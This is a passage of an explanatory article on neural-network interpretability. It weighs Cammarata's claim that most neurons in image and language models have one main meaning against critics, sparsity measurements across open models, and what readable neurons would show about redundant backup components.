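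The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining the image model. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% are in a retrained model with the same size and training data but later improvements in architecture. For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He adds that these figures depend on how far the auditor looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

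If he is right about superposition, features mostly don't overlap in the way that McGrath and colleagues suggested as one explanation for compensation. That explanation would then be much less plausible.

Cammarata's image models also suggest how a readable network could become more redundant as it grows. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. If one of those were removed, the model might still recognize the car from more general evidence. He doesn't test this, but it would be partial redundancy in which every component had a clear label.

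Critics have mostly disputed the size of the claim. An earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the newsletter thezvi points out that this figure and the new 90% are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so the doubt is about how he decides what counts as one meaning.

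Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on several of the self-repair studies, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture, and he still thinks several of the examples look like mixtures of meanings. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

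A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), made more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Its authors include Cammarata and Thomas McGrath, the latter of whom led the work on the Hydra effect. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's neuron blocks on each pass raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by just 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single group of related functions or one group that mattered much more than the rest.

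They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and used it to simulate how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. In the range where neurons fire strongly, the simulations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron. This test is more demanding than judging whether a description looks right, but it covers one neuron at a time.

The 2.9% result comes from only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by factors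 of 1.4 to 6.1.

The same post raises doubts about the favorable figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one block of neurons that is always active. Under their rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons if that block is counted, and 7.8% if only the selected blocks are counted. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the limit.

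The loss on any token reflects everything the model is tracking, which may include grammar, topic, style and several possible continuations, so none of these counts measures how many parts it takes to explain one behavior. But the results show that a small percentage of a model's parts can still be a very large number. An account that listed 286,000 readable neurons would be compact only if it could also group them under far fewer rules.

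### What readable neurons would settle about redundancy

Even if Cammarata's 90% figure were entirely correct, it wouldn't show whether a behavior had backups, because a component can be both easy to interpret and redundant. For example, several of the backup heads in GPT-2 small plainly copy names. A neuron that nobody can interpret could also be the only route to an answer.

The sparsity test is particularly poor at detecting backups. A dormant backup contributes little while the main component is working, so it may well be among the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed. Removing it would hardly change the loss, which would count as evidence that the network is sparse. The backup would matter only if the main component failed, and the test doesn't cause that failure.

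A small change would make the experiment informative. A researcher could record which activations are weak in the intact model, then ablate one strong neuron twice, once with everything else present and once with the weak activations held at zero. If removing the strong neuron did more damage in the second run, some of the weak activations had been compensating for it in the first. The list of weak activations has to come from the intact model, because a backup that became strong after the ablation would be left off a new list and would not be zeroed.

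A label for one neuron also leaves out how it acts with others. Hindustan Times describes Nanda's concern that a neuron with a harmless meaning could be part of something dangerous when it fires with another. Redundancy also involves combinations, because whether a neuron matters depends on which others are working. Cammarata's view of neurons is compatible with this. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares them to control flow and says it is better to ask what a neuron lets through than whether it has one meaning.

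Accurate labels would still make redundancy easier to study. Researchers could use a complete set of labels to look for the backups of any behavior in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues did for name-copying heads. Where ablation gives identical results because two components can each supply the answer, knowing what each one reads could also show whether they are copies that fail together or different mechanisms that can fail separately.
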